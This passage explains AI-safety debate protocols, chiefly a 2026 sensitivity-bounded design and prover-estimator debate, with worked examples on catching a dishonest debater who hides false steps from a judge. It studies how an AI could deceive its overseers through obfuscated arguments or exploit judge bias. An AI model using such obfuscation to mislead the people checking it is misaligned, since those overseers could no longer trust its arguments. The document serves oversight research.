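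Honest arguments can look just as fragile. One honest physics argument contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The largest difference between the debaters' probabilities for the claims at the ends of its branches was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. To meet that condition, an argument must either be short or stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

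*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an earlier protocol that avoids the problem by requiring a complete argument. One debater writes out every step in a form that a person could judge, the opponent points to a false step, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent can find the error by redoing the steps, but a complete argument may be far too long for anyone to write.

### The rules of the 2026 protocol

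Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call their two debaters Alice and Bob. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The rule must give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. They also agree on the number of rounds and on a limit for ρ, a measure of how sensitive an argument is to errors. The debate then proceeds as follows:

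1. Alice says whether the original claim is true.
2. Alice divides it into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If these answers don't lead to Alice's conclusion under the agreed rule, Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for this set of answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must defend the answer to that sub-claim in the next round, in the same way.
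5. After the last round, the judge checks the one remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with Alice's answer to it.

Bob never has to know which answer is false, only how the conclusion depends on the answers.

### A majority of 99 papers

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept her claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Each sub-claim is that one of these papers is sound and supports the assumption.

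If Alice counts 66 supporting papers but the original claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it. At least 17 of the 66 answers must be false, so checking one at random finds a false answer at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. If Alice counts only 50, a single false answer is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it.

| Papers Alice counts as supporting | Fewest false answers if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a false answer | ρ |
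|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | at least 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers. If she truthfully reports 50, she loses the debate even though the claim is true.

### Calculating ρ

The measure ρ is called fractional block sensitivity, and it comes from the mathematics of functions with yes-or-no inputs. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form one. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then

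ρ = the smallest possible total, t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

where q is the number of sub-claims. For the 66 papers, the best choice is a weight of 1/17 for each supporting paper and zero for the rest, which gives 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

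Sub-claims can have different weights, so that Bob checks the most important ones more often. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the papers studied the right kind of data. An error about this alone would overturn the conclusion, so this sub-claim needs a weight of 1, and ρ rises to about 4.9. Bob would check it about one time in five, and each supporting paper only one time in 83.

In a chain of q steps that must all hold, such as a proof, any single false step reverses the conclusion. Each step is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q. If exactly one of 99 steps is false, checking one step at random finds it one time in 99.

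### Three rounds of debate

If Alice's original answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false answer. After d rounds, the judge finds a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1/64 for one run of the debate. Running the debate 190 times gives at least about a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, since 1 − (63/64)¹⁹⁰ is about 0.95. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive search would need to check 99³, or 970,299, final sub-claims.

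If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice wins every run as long as she can answer all the sub-claims correctly and find a way to divide the claim that stays within the limit. A single loss therefore proves that something is wrong, and repeating the debate raises the hit rate without adding false alarms.

These guarantees hold for every individual question and against any strategy the opponent uses. In game theory terms, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters.

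Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose that ρ is at least 4 at every step of a three-level argument and that all the final questions are different. By their formula, any method that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 58 judgments (0.9 × 64, rounded up). With fewer, the method would too often fail to distinguish the actual human judgments from another set that would reverse the conclusion. The protocol's 190 runs are about three times this minimum, and the ratio stays roughly the same for larger ρ and d.

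The minimum counts the questions that Bob investigates as well as those put to the judge. If Bob had time to examine all 970,299 final sub-claims, he could find a false one and show the judge only that. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Finding the false sub-claim can therefore take more work than judging it.

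### How it improves on prover-estimator debate

The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced that earlier protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments. In it, Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns more the larger Bob's error is. The last round compares Bob's estimate with the judge's verdict.

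Suppose Alice hides one false step among 100 and neither debater can find it. Bob can call each step 99% likely to be true. Whichever step Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing.

But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. Bob could say exactly one of the 100 steps is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every estimate would be within one point of the truth, yet together they would imply that the conclusion was certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates can affect the conclusion only slightly. Their measure of stability is the same as ρ. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, Bob would have to underestimate the probabilities for at least some of them by 26 points or more to make the conclusion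 look certainly false.

Prover-estimator debate has weaker guarantees than the new protocol. A dishonest Alice does badly on average over many questions, but not necessarily on each one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. In the new protocol, Bob can follow the same procedure against every opponent. The calculation this protocol requires is easy for a majority vote, but a complicated rule for 99 sub-claims could have up to 2⁹⁹ − 1 sensitive blocks. The method therefore seems best suited to simple rules or small numbers of sub-claims.

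An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others. This error made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it, corrected the definition to use each sub-claim's overall probability, and later helped design the new protocol.

Neither protocol has yet worked in training. Li and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY, the reading test used in earlier debate experiments. Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the original claim, and the accuracy of the smallest Bob stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn.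 Their models were very small and they did not test obfuscated arguments, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

### True arguments that depend on every step

The new protocol does not make it easier to find one false step in a long proof. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, Alice could divide a 64-step proof into four parts, each part into four smaller parts, and each of those into four steps. Every division would have a ρ of 4 and pass Bob's test. But if one step were false, a run would have a 1/64 chance of finding it, and 190 runs would take more checks than reading all 64 steps once. A longer proof would exceed the limit, even if every step were true.

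Alice can't avoid this by switching to a majority vote, because the rule has to give the right conclusion. Most lines of Apple's "goto fail" code were correct, but the function was still unsafe. Similarly, if 99 tests use valid signatures and one uses a forged signature, only the last test checks whether the code rejects forgeries.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a less technical account of the earlier protocol. In a comment on it, Barnes writes that the protocol's stability condition rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Barnes adds that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The revised definition does not remove this objection, because a chain of q steps still has ρ = q.

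Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. This is reasonable for a review of published studies, where any one paper could be wrong, but less convincing for mathematics and code, where a correct argument may have to depend on every step. They suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for less exact ones. That would help when someone can formalise the proof, but many arguments about code or science combine exact steps with human judgments.

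Li and colleagues describe the limit on ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and spending more computation on checking them. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 would let Alice count as few as 55 supporting papers instead of 66. But over three rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer would fall from 1/64 to 1/1,000, and it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching one.

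### When the judge is wrong

Li and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, which gives a fixed answer to each question and is right by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and repeated runs give them more chances to make one. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final sub-claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time.

Allowing Alice a few losses would help, but an honest Alice may lose only slightly less often than a dishonest one. If the judge wrongly decided 1% of true sub-claims and 1% of false ones, an honest Alice would lose about two of the 190 runs on average. A dishonest Alice with the minimum 1/64 chance of reaching a false answer in each run would lose about five. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more runs.

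Taking the majority answer from several people would reduce random mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest this as a way to make a task robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers doesn't change the result. They show that a weak verifier can then check a single AI model, without a second debater, by testing a sample of those answers. But their condition treats all answers alike, so a task is fragile if one sub-claim among many decides the result. Li and colleagues' unequal weights let Bob check such a sub-claim more often.

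However, if most people consistently accept a false claim, both protocols treat it as true, and Alice can build an argument on it. Asked about this, Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He gave the example of using AI to automate safety research, where people may be too optimistic about new safety schemes.

Mistaken verdicts could do more damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes m mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of m × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, the extra mistakes can be kept close to k. The constructed problems are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate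 how common they are in practice.
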